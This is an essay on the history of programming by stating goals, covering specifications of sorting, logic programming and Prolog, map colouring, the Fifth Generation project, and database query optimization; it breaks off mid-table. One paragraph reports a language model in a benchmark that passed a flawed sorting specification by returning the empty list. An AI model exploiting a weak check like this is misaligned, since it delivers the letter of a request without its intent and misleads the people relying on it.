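# Programming by stating goals: what logic programming, formal specification, program synthesis and genetic programming promised, and where the difficulty went

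## What it means to program by stating goals

In programming by stating goals, a person writes down the result they want and a machine finds the steps that produce it. Computer scientists call such a description a declarative program, whereas an ordinary, procedural program lists the steps. Declarative approaches developed since the 1960s include logic programming, database query languages, constraint solvers, program synthesis and genetic programming. Asking a language model in plain English for a program is another form of programming by stating goals.

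The wording of the promise has hardly changed. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested language models on writing programs together with proofs of their correctness. They imagined a future in which "humans do not need to write programs, only specs". A spec, or specification, states what a program must do, so that someone can judge the program's behaviour against it. Writing a correct spec takes some care, even for a task as small as sorting a list.

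### Sorting a list

Insertion sort is one of many procedures for putting numbers in ascending order. It starts with an empty result and adds the numbers one at a time. For each number, it searches the result from the left for a number at least as large and inserts the new number in front of it, or at the end if there is none. For the list [3, 1, 2], the result grows from [3] to [1, 3] and then to [1, 2, 3]. A clerk could follow these steps without knowing what they were for.

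A declarative instruction states a goal without naming a method, such as "the output is in ascending order." A program can meet this goal by ignoring its input and returning the empty list, which has no elements out of order. To rule this out, the instruction must also require the output to be a permutation, or rearrangement, of the input. *Week 9*, a set of course notes for Lean (a language in which a computer checks proofs), states that the sorted version of every list is in order and is a permutation of the original.

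The English commentary in the notes then contains a mistake. It says that if the permutation condition were the only one, the empty list would satisfy it, which is false for any non-empty input. The unchanged input would always satisfy it. Lean can check the formal definitions and proofs in such a file, but not the English sentences around them.

"Rearrangement" needs a definition too. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) treats two lists as permutations of each other when every element of either one occurs in the other, and limits this definition to lists without repeats. Without that limit, a program could turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2 and still pass. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial for a programming language built around proof, leaves this very hole in its sorting specification on purpose, and has the reader mend it as an exercise. *Theory Sort*, from a public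 archive of computer-checked proofs, avoids the hole by comparing multisets, which are collections that record how many times each element occurs:

for every list l: sorted(sort(l)) and mset(sort(l)) = mset(l)

Requiring the output to be in order and a rearrangement of the input is enough to specify sorting for plain numbers, but it may not be enough for records. Suppose a company sorts an alphabetical staff list by department and wants people in the same department to stay in alphabetical order. A "stable" sort guarantees this, but the two requirements alone do not. *What is a sorting function* (Henglein, 2008) is devoted to defining sorting functions by input and output alone, and it defines stable ones separately. *Djinnlang* (2026), which describes a programming language with a language model inside its compiler, calls sorting "the canonical example for any specification language". It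 requires the model to prove that the comparison it sorts by is a total order, one that ranks any two different elements one way or the other, because otherwise several different outputs could all count as sorted.

### Stating, solving and validating

That example involved three separate jobs. Stating is writing the goal down. Solving is finding something that meets the written goal, such as insertion sort. Validating is checking that the written goal is the one the person meant, as somebody did when they noticed that the empty list would pass. Stating and validating together make up the specification burden, the human work of writing a goal precisely enough to act on and making sure it is the right one.

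A machine can sort a list without being given a sorting method. *Functional Logic Programming* (2026) includes a program that generates rearrangements of the input and keeps one that is in order. This runs the specification directly, but the number of rearrangements grows so fast with the length of the list that the method is useless for long ones. Any procedure that searches for something satisfying a statement is a solver, and the traditions differ largely in which solver they use.

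Solving is easy to confuse with a fourth activity, verification, which means showing that a program meets its written specification. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification from validation with two questions, which the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. The question for validation is "am I building the right product?" and the question for verification is "am I building the product right?" A program can pass verification and still be useless if the specification was wrong.

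*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) contains an extreme case, a theorem about a function that reorders a list of numbers to follow the order of another list. The theorem's postcondition, meaning what must hold of the output, is "True", which holds of any output. The theorem still establishes that the function returns some result instead of failing, for all inputs within certain length limits. But a reader who heard only that someone had proved a theorem about a sorting function could not infer that the function sorts.

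Weak specifications also turn up by accident. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the tasks on which their models had succeeded, five for each combination of language and data source, and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak. Given one flawed specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates, a model returned the empty list. Its proof was valid, and the fault lay entirely in the stating. (An evolved program has exploited a sorting test in a similar way, with no language model involved.)

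The division into jobs goes back to research on "automatic programming", the older name for much of this work. Robert Balzer, who worked on it at the Information Sciences Institute in California, argued in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1985) that an automatic compiler was not enough. Automatic programming also needed ways to acquire the specification, determine that it was the intended one, and translate it into a form low-level enough for the compiler to take over. The first corresponds to stating, the second to validating, and the third, together with the compiler, to solving.

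Ten years earlier, Balzer (1975) had proposed a similar scheme in *Imprecise Program Specification*, with four phases: problem acquisition, process transformation, model verification and automatic coding. His model verification is validation in Boehm's sense, because the user checks that the system is the one he wanted. Balzer assumed that the coding phase would produce only correct code, but he still held that program testing "cannot disappear", because the machine's model of the problem might be wrong. He expected debugging to survive for the same reason. Yet his project's list of eventual uses ended with an automatic optimizer that would eliminate the need for programmers. These two positions are compatible only if testing and debugging a statement of the problem does not count as programming, and much of the later argument depends on whether it does.

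### A moving target

According to *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981), many programmers in 1954 used "automatic programming" for systems that only let them write short names instead of numbers for machine instructions and storage addresses. Such a system is now called an assembler, and nobody thinks of it as automation. John Backus led the IBM group that built Fortran, a language in which scientists could write something close to ordinary formulas, and its compiler, the program that translates them into machine instructions. Backus (1958) still listed Fortran among automatic programming systems.

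Many programmers of the time doubted that a machine could write efficient code. Existing systems slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, and Backus recalls that audiences disbelieved his group's claims. The group considered the language easy and the compiler the real problem. The compiler took more than two years to build, instead of the six months the group had been telling customers, but it was very good. The IBM 704 had three index registers, small stores used for stepping through tables of data, and programmers working by hand had to allocate them. Fortran programmers never mentioned them. The compiler first produced a program for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers, simulated how often each part would run, and then revised the program to use only three.

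In its preliminary report of 1954, the group promised that Fortran "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Decades later, Backus called the group "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging. The promise was nearly right about coding, in the sense of writing machine instructions by hand. But in the same report, the group advised people to validate a program by hand, by "independently recreating the specifications for a problem from its FORTRAN formulation", which meant reading the program and working out what problem it solved.

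Each advance of this kind changed what people meant by automation. In 1985, during the argument over whether anyone could write reliable software for the American missile defence programme, the software engineer David Parnas said that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than the programmer then had (quoted in Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2023). He argued that if the input describes an algorithm, writing it is programming; otherwise, the resulting program is usually very slow, and people make mistakes in non-algorithmic specifications just as they do in algorithms. Mohammadi and colleagues' paper, *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise*, follows the announcements of the programmer's end from Fortran and Cobol through logic programming in the 1980s and reusable components in the 1990s to language models.

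Frederick Brooks, who had managed IBM's System/360 computer project, gave a less dismissive account in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". He divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties come from the software itself, whose interlocking concepts have to fit human institutions and keep changing with them. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as having to manage index registers. Brooks thought that high-level languages had removed many accidental difficulties, and reported that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He did not expect another gain that large. If accidental difficulties take up a share a of the work, removing all of them multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − a), so a tenfold gain requires them to take up nine-tenths of the work. Brooks doubted that they still did. He thought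 the hardest part was deciding precisely what to build, and held that clients cannot specify a modern system exactly until they have tried some version of it.

### The myths of automatic programming

In 1988, Charles Rich and Richard Waters, who ran the Programmer's Apprentice project at MIT, published a list of myths about automatic programming. *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992) gave a fuller version. Rich and Waters were criticizing what they called the "cocktail party" description, in which an end user who knows nothing about programming writes a brief requirement, and a system with no knowledge of the user's field turns it into an efficient program.

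Rich and Waters's objection begins with knowledge. When a company needs new accounting software, a manager's brief request goes to an accounting expert, then to a systems analyst and then to a programmer, and each of them adds detail. The request can be brief only because it is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent, and because the next person knows enough to fill it in. Barstow, in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, had reached a similar view from building a system for interpreting measurements from oil wells: knowledge of the field mattered at least as much as skill in deduction or programming. Rich and Waters concluded that a system could have at most two of three properties: being usable by anyone, working in every field and running without human help. They saw no hint that artificial intelligence was close to expertise in every field. This part of their argument is weaker now,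 because today's language models have much broader knowledge than it allowed for.

The myth that requirements can be complete is harder to dispel. Rich and Waters use the example of a cash machine, where the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and receives money. This description leaves out what the screens look like, what protects the stored passwords from fraud within the bank, and what happens when the line to the central computer fails halfway through. The list of such details has no natural end, and Rich and Waters compare requirements to a contract, which either party can cheat on without breaking its letter. So an automatic system, like a human programmer, has to make a good-faith effort to satisfy the spirit of a request, rather than do the least that will pass, as the sorting program that returns an empty list does.

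The remaining myths concern how people would work. Users would still go back and forth with the machine rather than hand over their requirements once, because they find out what they want by looking at early versions. Programming would also continue. Spreadsheets let people get results without hiring a programmer, but keeping a complex spreadsheet in order over the years is very like maintaining a program. Large projects would continue as well, since people would use the savings to build larger systems.

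Rich and Waters also compared the languages in which a user might state a goal. Their test problem was a function that reads a string such as "132" as an octal (base-eight) number and returns its value, here 90, or returns −1 if the string is not valid octal.

| Way of stating the goal | On the octal problem | Verdict of Rich and Waters in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | A short paragraph, with no word on plus or minus signs or on numbers too large to store | Attractive for its huge vocabulary and its tolerance of vagueness, but far beyond the machines of the time |
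| Special-purpose notation | A diagram that is exact about valid input but has no rule for numbers too large | Good within a narrow field, essentially useless outside it, and hard to combine with other notations |
| Examples | Six pairs of input and output, which leave open what to do with a plus sign or letters | Useful only as a supplement or in a narrow field |
| Logic | Precise, but a reader cannot easily tell that the formula defines the octal value | The most general, but computationally intractable, and hard for most people to write or read |
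| Very high level languages | A short program using sets and sequences, which settles every case | Compact, but the user needs training and the compiled code is only moderately efficient |

The verdict on English has held up least well. Bursuc and colleagues cite Google's report that people there were already creating over 30% of its software from descriptions in natural language. The English paragraph still has gaps, however, because the text itself leaves cases unspecified. Even a better reader can only guess whether to allow a minus sign. The very high level program has no gaps, but that doesn't make all its behaviour desirable. If a number is too large to store, the calculation overflows, which is probably not what anybody wanted.

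### Does the difficulty move or disappear?

People have drawn two opposed conclusions from this history. One is that difficulty is conserved, so whatever work the machine takes over in solving a problem comes back to the person as a longer statement, more checking, or advice to the solver on how to search. Parnas's remark tends to support this view, and so does an episode in Rich and Waters. SETL, the very high level language in their comparison, was supposed to free programmers from choosing how to store their data. Its compiler often chose poorly, so its designers let programmers recommend a choice, but programmers could find it very hard to know what to recommend.

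The other conclusion is that part of the difficulty really disappears. Fortran's handling of index registers is good evidence. Writing the compiler was hard, but that work was done once for everybody, and Fortran programs did not grow longer to make up for it. Brooks can consistently hold that accidental difficulties disappear in this way and that essential ones do not.

A fair test of whether stating goals makes programming easier would hold the task fixed and count the human hours spent on stating, solving and validating it, with the labour of building the solver shared among everyone who uses it. The fact that programmers still exist is weak evidence either way, because if cheaper programming leads people to ask for bigger systems, as Rich and Waters predicted, the profession can stay busy while each given task gets easier. A shorter program is also weak evidence, since the missing work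 may have gone into checking it. Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish the gap between what a user means and what the user writes from the gap between what the user writes and how a language model interprets it, and closing the second gap does not narrow the first.

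## Logic programming: rewriting the logic so that the machine can run it

In logic programming, a program is a set of statements in formal logic, and running the program means proving something from those statements. The idea took shape in the early 1970s, mainly through Robert Kowalski, a logician at Edinburgh, and Alain Colmerauer, a computer scientist in Marseille who wanted people to converse with a computer in French. Colmerauer and his colleague Philippe Roussel designed Prolog, still the best-known logic programming language, in the summer of 1972. The specification and the program use the same notation and are sometimes the same text, so if the programmer has to do part of the solver's work, that work is visible as a change to the text.

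### From rules to steps

Most logic programs consist of Horn clauses, which are rules with one conclusion and any number of conditions. Kowalski (1979), in *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, used the definition of a grandparent as an example:

x is a grandparent of y if x is a parent of z and z is a parent of y

A clause with no conditions is simply a fact. Suppose the program also contains three facts, in this order: Ann is a parent of Ben, Ann is a parent of Carl, and Carl is a parent of Dina. A user asks whether Ann is a grandparent of Dina. The machine works top-down, meaning backwards from the question:

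1. It matches the question with the conclusion of the rule, so x stands for Ann and y for Dina.
2. It replaces the question with the rule's conditions, "Ann is a parent of z" and "z is a parent of Dina".
3. It takes the condition on the left and looks for a clause that matches. The fact about Ben comes first, so z becomes Ben in both conditions.
4. It now has to prove that Ben is a parent of Dina, and no clause matches. It therefore backtracks, which means that it undoes its latest choice and takes the next clause that fits. Now z is Carl.
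5. It has to prove that Carl is a parent of Dina, which is a fact. Nothing remains to prove, so the answer is yes.

Logicians call each replacement a resolution step. If the user asks instead whose grandparent Ann is, the machine leaves y open, takes the same kind of steps and gets the answer, Dina, from the finished proof. The rule can therefore be read declaratively, as a true statement about families, or procedurally, as a method for finding grandparents.

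The same rule can support several methods. To check whether Ann is Dina's grandparent, it is usually quicker to start from Dina, who has at most two parents, than from Ann, who may have many children. To list all of Ann's grandchildren, it is quicker to start from Ann. A machine could also work bottom-up, deriving every grandparent in the family from the facts before it processes the question. The equation in Kowalski's title reflects this distinction between the rule and the method. Logic is the knowledge used to solve the problem, and it determines which answers are correct. Control is the choice of which rules to apply and in what order, and it affects only efficiency. Kowalski wanted programmers to be able to write clear logic and then speed it up by changing only the control, without risking correctness. He credited Pat Hayes, his collaborator at Edinburgh, with first proposing that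 computation is controlled deduction.

### Is a specification a slow program?

Kowalski (1984), in *The relation between logic programming and logic specification*, argued that a program and a complete specification, one that fully defines the relation to be computed, differ only in efficiency. If the specification implies that an answer exists, a complete theorem prover (one that eventually finds every proof) will produce the answer without anyone writing a program.

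Some of his examples support this well. A set X is a subset of a set Y if every member of X is a member of Y. A typical Prolog program checks this by working through a list recursively, but a machine can also run the definition directly, by looking for a member of X that is missing from Y, and this can be faster. Kowalski suspected that people had wasted some of the effort they put into deriving programs from specifications. Another example was a fragment of a medical expert system, with a rule that recommends a drug if the drug suppresses something the patient has complained of and is not unsuitable for that patient. The fragment had no specification apart from the informal requirement to reflect medical knowledge, and it ran fast enough to need no separate program.

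Sorting is less efficient. Kowalski's rule for it has the two familiar conditions, that the output must be a permutation of the input and must be in order. A machine that runs the rule from left to right generates whole permutations and checks them one at a time. A list of n different numbers has n! permutations, or 3,628,800 for ten numbers.

Better control helps a good deal. The machine can alternate between the two conditions, a technique called coroutining, and abandon a permutation as soon as two numbers are out of order. It then extends only partial lists that are already in ascending order. Ten different numbers have 1,024 of those, one for each subset. But the count still doubles with each number added to the list, so a big improvement requires different logic.

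van Emden (1974), in *First order predicate logic as a high-level program language*, gave such logic in five clauses based on quicksort, an algorithm by Tony Hoare. To sort a list, take its first number, split the rest into the numbers that are greater and those that are not, sort both parts, and join them with the first number in between. Given [1, 8, 2], the machine sets 1 aside and splits the rest into an empty list and [8, 2]. It then sets 8 aside and is left with [2] and an empty list, and joining the pieces gives [1, 2, 8]. As long as the machine treats "greater" and "not greater" as the two outcomes of one test, only one clause ever applies, so there is nothing to search. Even the simplest control, always taking the leftmost condition, is enough.

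| Method | Ten numbers | Twenty numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Generate whole permutations and check each | Up to 3,628,800 permutations | Up to about 2.4 billion billion permutations |
| Check the order while building the permutation | Up to 1,024 ordered partial lists | Up to 1,048,576 ordered partial lists |
| Quicksort clauses | At most 45 pairs of numbers compared | At most 190 pairs of numbers compared |

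Maarten van Emden, who worked with Kowalski at Edinburgh, blamed the permutation rule itself. He suspected that no theorem prover could get an acceptable sorting algorithm out of that rule, whereas most earlier researchers had hoped to fix such failures with a better search strategy. The rule splits the problem into two conditions that the machine can't solve independently, because every permutation it proposes must also meet the other condition. He also suspected that checking for a permutation is no easier than sorting. The quicksort clauses avoid both problems and are still true statements about sorted lists. Van Emden remarked that this specification "not only acts like a program; it also reads like one", but he could write it only because Hoare had already invented the algorithm.

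Kowalski accepted that some specifications cannot run as fast as a program, however they are executed. One of his examples was the greatest common divisor of two numbers, defined as the largest number that divides both. Euclid's method of repeated division is much faster than executing this definition. Kowalski showed that the method follows logically from the definition, but he said that the derivation took mathematical ingenuity. Even a small change in wording can affect speed. A list is ordered if every number is no larger than all later ones, or equivalently if every number is no larger than the next. For a list of n numbers, checking the first condition takes time proportional to n², while checking the second takes time proportional to n.

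So it is true in principle that only efficiency separates a specification from a program, but most of the programmer's work goes into that efficiency. At a billion permutations a second, the permutation rule could take 77 years to sort twenty numbers. When Kowalski presented his paper, the computer scientist Donald Sannella objected that some specifications give programs that never stop. Kowalski replied that a complete theorem prover would still find any answer whose existence the specification implied, though inefficiently. Another listener, M. M. Lehman, thought that people never get a specification right to begin with. Kowalski largely agreed, but said that running the specification would help them find the mistakes. Specialists in formal specification later disputed this.

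### Colouring a map

Sorting might be an unlucky example, since the fast algorithm looks so unlike the definition. McCarthy (1983), in *Coloring Maps and the Kowalski Doctrine*, examined a problem where a large improvement needs no new logic at all. John McCarthy, the creator of the programming language Lisp, took a Prolog program by Luís Moniz Pereira and António Porto that colours a map with four colours so that neighbouring countries always differ. Part of the program lists the pairs of colours that may meet at a border: yellow and blue, yellow and red, yellow and green, blue and yellow, and so on. The rest states the goal for a particular map. Their example has six countries and eleven conditions, one for each shared border:

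1–2, 1–3, 1–5, 1–6, 2–3, 2–4, 2–5, 2–6, 3–4, 3–6, 5–6

Prolog works through the conditions from left to right. It makes country 1 yellow and countries 2, 3, 5 and 6 blue, because the first four conditions compare those countries only with country 1. The condition 2–3 then fails, since both countries are blue. Prolog undoes its most recent choice, the colour of country 6, although that colour has nothing to do with the clash and the obvious repair is to change country 3. It tries all nine combinations of colours for countries 5 and 6 before it changes country 3. By a hand count, conditions fail 24 times before the program reaches a valid colouring.

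Pereira and Porto proposed a cleverer form of backtracking that changes one of the countries involved in the clash. McCarthy thought that even this did not do full justice to the logic of the program, and he turned to a paper of 1879 by Alfred Kempe. Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was wrong, but later mathematicians kept using his ideas. One of them is that a country with three or fewer neighbours can wait until the end, because its neighbours use up at most three colours. Once such countries are set aside, others have fewer neighbours left and may be able to wait too. In the example, country 4 has two neighbours and country 5 has three. Without them, each of the remaining countries has three, so all of them can wait and the map reduces to nothing. Colouring the countries in the reverse order, 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 5, always leaves a colour for the next one. McCarthy rearranged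 the conditions to follow this order:

1–2, 1–3, 1–6, 2–3, 2–6, 3–6, 2–4, 3–4, 1–5, 2–5, 5–6

These are the same eleven conditions joined by "and", so the two programs are logically equivalent, but the number of failed conditions drops from 24 to six. McCarthy wrote that a country never has to change colour once it has one that is compatible with the countries before it. This is not quite true of the order he printed. The program colours country 6 before it compares countries 2 and 3, so it tries three colours for country 6 when country 3 is the one that has to change. Swapping the 1–6 and 2–3 conditions fixes this and leaves four failures. The saving is small only because the map is small. McCarthy reported that the maps of the American states and of the countries of Europe, Asia, Africa and South America can all be reduced in the same way until nothing is left.

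The logic has not changed, but as McCarthy observed, "the programmer has done the control." He wanted to know whether someone could add Kempe's idea to the original program as control, without rewriting the goal by hand. A compiler could try to prove, for each country, that some colour will be left whatever colours its neighbours have. But in most programs hardly anything can be postponed like this, so trying everywhere would be wasteful, and the programmer might have to mark the places worth trying. Colmerauer wrote a Prolog program that rearranged the goal automatically, but a program free to rewrite another can change the other program's logic as well as its control. Hervé Gallaire, who had designed a system for specifying control, told McCarthy that the system could not express Kempe's idea but could do so with a small modification.

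Kempe also found a way to postpone colouring countries with four neighbours. Suppose the neighbours of an uncoloured country are, in order around it, blue, green, yellow and red. Kempe's method starts from the blue neighbour and collects every country that can be reached from it through only blue and yellow countries. If the yellow neighbour is not in the collection, swapping blue and yellow throughout the collection keeps the colouring valid and turns the blue neighbour yellow, which frees blue for the uncoloured country. If the yellow neighbour is in the collection, a chain of blue and yellow countries joins the two neighbours. On a flat map, this chain cuts the green neighbour off from the red one. Swapping red and green in the countries connected to the red neighbour through only red and green countries then turns that neighbour green and frees red.

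This is much harder to express as control. Letting a country wait only changes the order of the choices, whereas Kempe's swap revises a partial colouring that was already valid, changing a whole group of countries at once. The swap also depends on which neighbours lie opposite each other, and a list of shared borders doesn't contain that information. Either somebody would have to add each country's neighbours, in clockwise order, to the statement of the problem, or the machine would have to try different pairs of neighbours, presumably with more computation. McCarthy concluded that these methods needed control mechanisms far beyond any contemplated in the Prolog literature. He returned to the problem in *How to control reasoning* (1985), a set of working notes. He wrote that researchers had been proposing since the early 1970s to control a theorem prover by giving it sentences about what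 it ought to do, but nobody had found out what form the sentences should take or how the prover should use them.

### Order, loops and the cut

Prolog avoids this problem by having one fixed strategy. Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022), in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, treat depth-first search as part of what makes a language Prolog. It usually means that the system tries clauses from top to bottom and conditions from left to right, and follows each line of proof to its end before it tries another. This lets a programmer predict how much time and memory a program will use. But it also means that the order of the text matters, although it has no significance in logic. Consider two rules about ancestors:

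x is an ancestor of y if x is an ancestor of z and z is a parent of y

x is an ancestor of y if x is a parent of y

When someone asks whether Ann is an ancestor of Dina, Prolog applies the top rule and gets the condition "Ann is an ancestor of z". The top rule matches this condition too, so Prolog keeps applying it until it runs out of memory, without ever reaching the facts about the family. Putting the other rule on top gets the right answer to this question, but Prolog will still run for ever if someone asks whether Dina is an ancestor of Ann. To prevent that, the programmer also has to rewrite the longer rule so that it begins with "x is a parent of z", even though all these versions define the same ancestors.

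In the discussion of Kowalski's 1984 paper, M. J. Rogers complained that Prolog programs seemed much harder to check than ordinary ones. Kowalski answered that a person can verify a pure logic program without thinking about how it runs, but that Prolog programmers may need to control the order of clauses to avoid loops. Anyone verifying the program then has to consider how it runs, and backtracking can make this more complicated than for a conventional program. In such cases, using a simple solver makes the program harder to verify as well as to write.

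The cut makes this worse. It is a command that a programmer places among the conditions of a rule, and when Prolog reaches it, Prolog discards the alternatives to the choices it has made since it began to use that rule. Körner and colleagues credit it with helping to make Prolog a practical language, because it prevents useless searching. A programmer might use it to find the larger of two numbers:

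The larger of x and y is x if x is at least y, and cut

The larger of x and y is y

For 3 and 1, the first rule gives 3 and the cut discards the second rule. For 1 and 3, the first rule fails before it reaches the cut, so the second gives 3. Both results are right, but the second rule is false as a statement and can produce a wrong answer. If someone asks Prolog to confirm that 1 is the larger of 3 and 1, the first rule doesn't match, because its answer would be 3. Prolog never reaches the cut, so it tries the second rule and answers yes. If the programmer adds "if y is greater than x" to the second rule, both rules are true and the cut only saves time. Without that condition, a reader has to know how Prolog runs to know what the program means.

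Negation in Prolog is also sensitive to order. Prolog takes "not A" to hold when it fails to prove A, which works for testing a particular case but not for finding one. In Kowalski's medical example, suppose John has a peptic ulcer, which aspirin aggravates. Asked for a drug that is not unsuitable for John, Prolog finds that aspirin is unsuitable and wrongly reports that there is no answer, even though the rules also mention lomotil and nothing in them makes it unsuitable for him. The rule for prescribing works because an earlier condition picks out a particular drug before Prolog reaches the negation.

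Prolog still saved a lot of labour. Van Emden reported that David Warren wrote a planning program in it in only about a week, and that the program was faster than the original version of STRIPS, a well-known planner, on the examples tried. Warren later wrote a Prolog compiler that, according to Körner and colleagues, rivalled Lisp systems in speed and memory use.

### Change the control or change the logic?

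In *The Early Years of Logic Programming*, Kowalski (1988) described his disagreement with Hayes over whether programmers should change the logic to make a program efficient. Hayes argued that they should leave the description of the problem alone and vary only the control, an approach he called Golux. Kowalski held that they must be prepared to alter the logic to get the behaviour they want from a given form of control. In Prolog the control is fixed, so they can improve the algorithm only by improving the logic. Kowalski thought Golux was more like running specifications than writing programs, and he grouped McCarthy's treatment of map colouring with it.

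In a 1973 passage that van Emden quotes, Hayes wrote that an autonomous theorem prover of this kind would "never be sufficiently powerful to cope with complex problems". He wanted people to supply the control, separately from the logic. Van Emden countered that an autonomous prover ran his quicksort clauses efficiently, but he had chosen those clauses with great care to suit the prover. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about where a person should write down the guidance for the search, and less about whether the search needed it.

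Hayes's approach is attractive for validation because a reader can check the statement of a problem without considering how it runs. However, it lacked a good language for the control, and McCarthy's notes suggest that nobody had found one by 1985. Kowalski's approach worked with existing systems, but the resulting text is further from what the user would naturally write. Kowalski admitted in 1984 that a logic program transformed to run efficiently would be "less obviously correct". He proposed keeping the clear specification and deriving the faster program from it by the rules of logic. This preserves the meaning, provided that somebody has the ingenuity to find the derivation. But people must then write a specification, a program and a proof, when the original promise was that the specification would be enough.

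### The Fifth Generation

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, the largest investment of the period in logic programming. Its goal was to build parallel computers, which have many processors working at once, and to use them for artificial intelligence. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports an investment of ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and a staff of around 100 young engineers. Kazuhiro Fuchi, of the institute that ran the project, argued in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987) that logic programming was extremely well suited to processing natural language, and named machine translation as a typical use.

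Logic programming seemed well suited to parallel machines, since logic doesn't prescribe the order of steps. But combining Prolog's backtracking with many processes running at once proved complicated. Ehud Shapiro, while visiting the institute, designed a concurrent language without backtracking. The project's own kernel language, KL1, grew out of a similar language by Kazunori Ueda.

In these "committed-choice" languages, each clause begins with a guard, a set of tests that decides whether the clause applies. Once one clause passes its guard, the system commits to it and drops the others. Suppose such a system had to show that Ann is Dina's grandparent by picking one of Ann's children. If it committed to Ben, it would fail, and it could not go back and try Carl. The programmer would have to take over the search that Prolog does automatically, either by writing a guard that picks the right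 child or by writing a procedure that collects all the children and checks each one.

Körner and colleagues believe that an essential part of Prolog's elegance and usefulness was lost in this change, which arguably reduced the impact of the whole project. In their view the word "kernel" reflected a wish to restore the search later, but KL1 kept its basic character to the end. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, attributes the change to the new machine's need for a general-purpose language that could express many kinds of parallel algorithm and describe a complete operating system. Logic programming was the "working hypothesis" under which the team designed that language. This is a reasonable defence of KL1, because an operating system has to respond to events as they happen and can't take back a message that another program has already acted on. But by the time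 KL1 was in use, the project was no longer testing whether people could state a problem and leave the search to the machine, so it is weaker evidence about stating goals than its fame suggests.

Sten-Åke Tärnlund, an early contributor to logic programming, called the project an "outstanding success" in his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, although the phrase comes from a paragraph thanking the project's leaders. Körner and colleagues more specifically credit it with results in parallel machines, scheduling, databases and automated reasoning, and with training a generation of Japanese researchers in fields that the country had covered poorly. The project also prompted action by other governments, including the European research programme ESPRIT.

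### What later systems took back

Since then, the builders of Prolog systems have taken over some of the work that programmers used to do. A plain system may have to look through thousands of facts to find Dina's parents. The Prolog system YAP builds an index while the program runs, based on the details in the question, so it can go straight to the relevant facts. Constraint solvers go further and rule out impossible values instead of trying them one by one.

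Verónica Dahl, who worked on Prolog in its early years, introduced a command that delays a condition until its variables have suitable values. This lets a system interleave conditions, as in the improved permutation sort. It also makes negation safe. In John's case, Prolog would test whether a drug was unsuitable only after another condition had named the drug. In Dahl's system the programmer wrote the instructions for when to wait, but MU-Prolog, which Lee Naish wrote in Melbourne in 1982, could generate some of them automatically.

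Tabling prevents many of the endless loops. A tabled system keeps a table of its queries and the answers found so far. When the ancestor rule leads back to "Ann is an ancestor of z", the system finds that query in the table and doesn't start it again. It takes the answers it already has, Ben and Carl, uses the rule to derive Dina from Carl, and stops when it finds no new answers. This works with the rules in either order, and also for data that contains cycles, such as flights between airports, where even the rewritten ancestor rule would loop. XSB introduced tabling to Prolog in 1994.

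Körner and colleagues report that tabling guarantees total correctness for pure programs without function symbols, which are symbols that build larger structures out of smaller ones. Total correctness means that the program gives the right answers and always stops. Tabling spares the programmer some work here, and the only addition to the problem statement is marking which rules to table. But Prolog builds lists with a function symbol, so the guarantee does not cover sorting them. Storing old answers in a table also would not turn the permutation rule into quicksort.

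## Databases and constraint solvers: search handed to the machine

Prolog works through a program in the order the programmer wrote it. A relational database system chooses its own order, usually well enough that the person writing the query never has to think about it. Constraint solvers also do the searching themselves, but their users still have to formulate the problem carefully.

### Codd's argument for hiding the access path

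In the 1960s, according to IBM's *The relational database*, computer specialists often had to write an entire program to fetch one piece of data, because they had to know how the records were linked on the tape. Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM, argued in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (1970) that this made programs fragile. His example was a data bank of parts and projects that also records how many of each part a project needs. Systems of the time stored such data as trees, and Codd listed five that could hold it. One lists projects under each part, another lists parts under each project, and the rest keep parts and projects in separate files.

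A program written for one of these trees to print the number, name and quantity of every part used in the project "alpha" will fail on at least three of the other four, because it either refers to a file that doesn't exist or never looks in the file that holds the data. Codd considered keeping each access path, or route to the data, until no program used it, but he thought the number of paths would become far too large. Programs could also depend on the order in which a system stored its records. In one system, IDS, programs that used an index had to mention it by name and stopped working if someone removed it.

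Codd proposed showing users only relations. A relation is an unordered set of rows with one value in each named column. Users would need to know only the names of the relations and their columns. Their requests could not mention access paths, so they would keep working when the paths changed. Codd did not discuss how to build such a system, which left open whether a machine could find good access paths by itself.

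### Choosing a join order

IBM's experimental database system System R, begun in 1975, put this to the test. People queried it in SQL, originally called SEQUEL, which its designers intended, as they explained in *SEQUEL*, for professional programmers and for people who use a database only now and then. Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues (1979), in *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System*, described its optimizer, the component that plans how to answer each query. Their example was a request for the name, salary, job title and department of every clerk who works in Denver. With more readable names, it looks like this:

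```
SELECT name, salary, title, dept_name
FROM employees, departments, jobs
WHERE title = 'Clerk'
  AND city = 'Denver'
  AND employees.dept_no = departments.dept_no
  AND employees.job_no = jobs.job_no
```

The last two conditions are joins, which match each employee's row with the rows for that person's department and job. Nothing in the query determines which table to read first.

Suppose the company has 100,000 employees, 500 departments spread evenly over 100 cities, and 50 jobs, one of which is clerk. The optimizer assumes that all departments are equally large and all jobs equally common, so it estimates 200 employees per department and 2,000 per job. Suppose also that indexes let the system go straight to the employees in a given department or job. If the system starts with the employees, it reads all 100,000 and looks up each one's department. If it starts with the departments, it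 finds the five in Denver, fetches their 1,000 employees and looks up each one's job.

| Order of the tables | Rows the system expects to read | Total |
|---|---|---|
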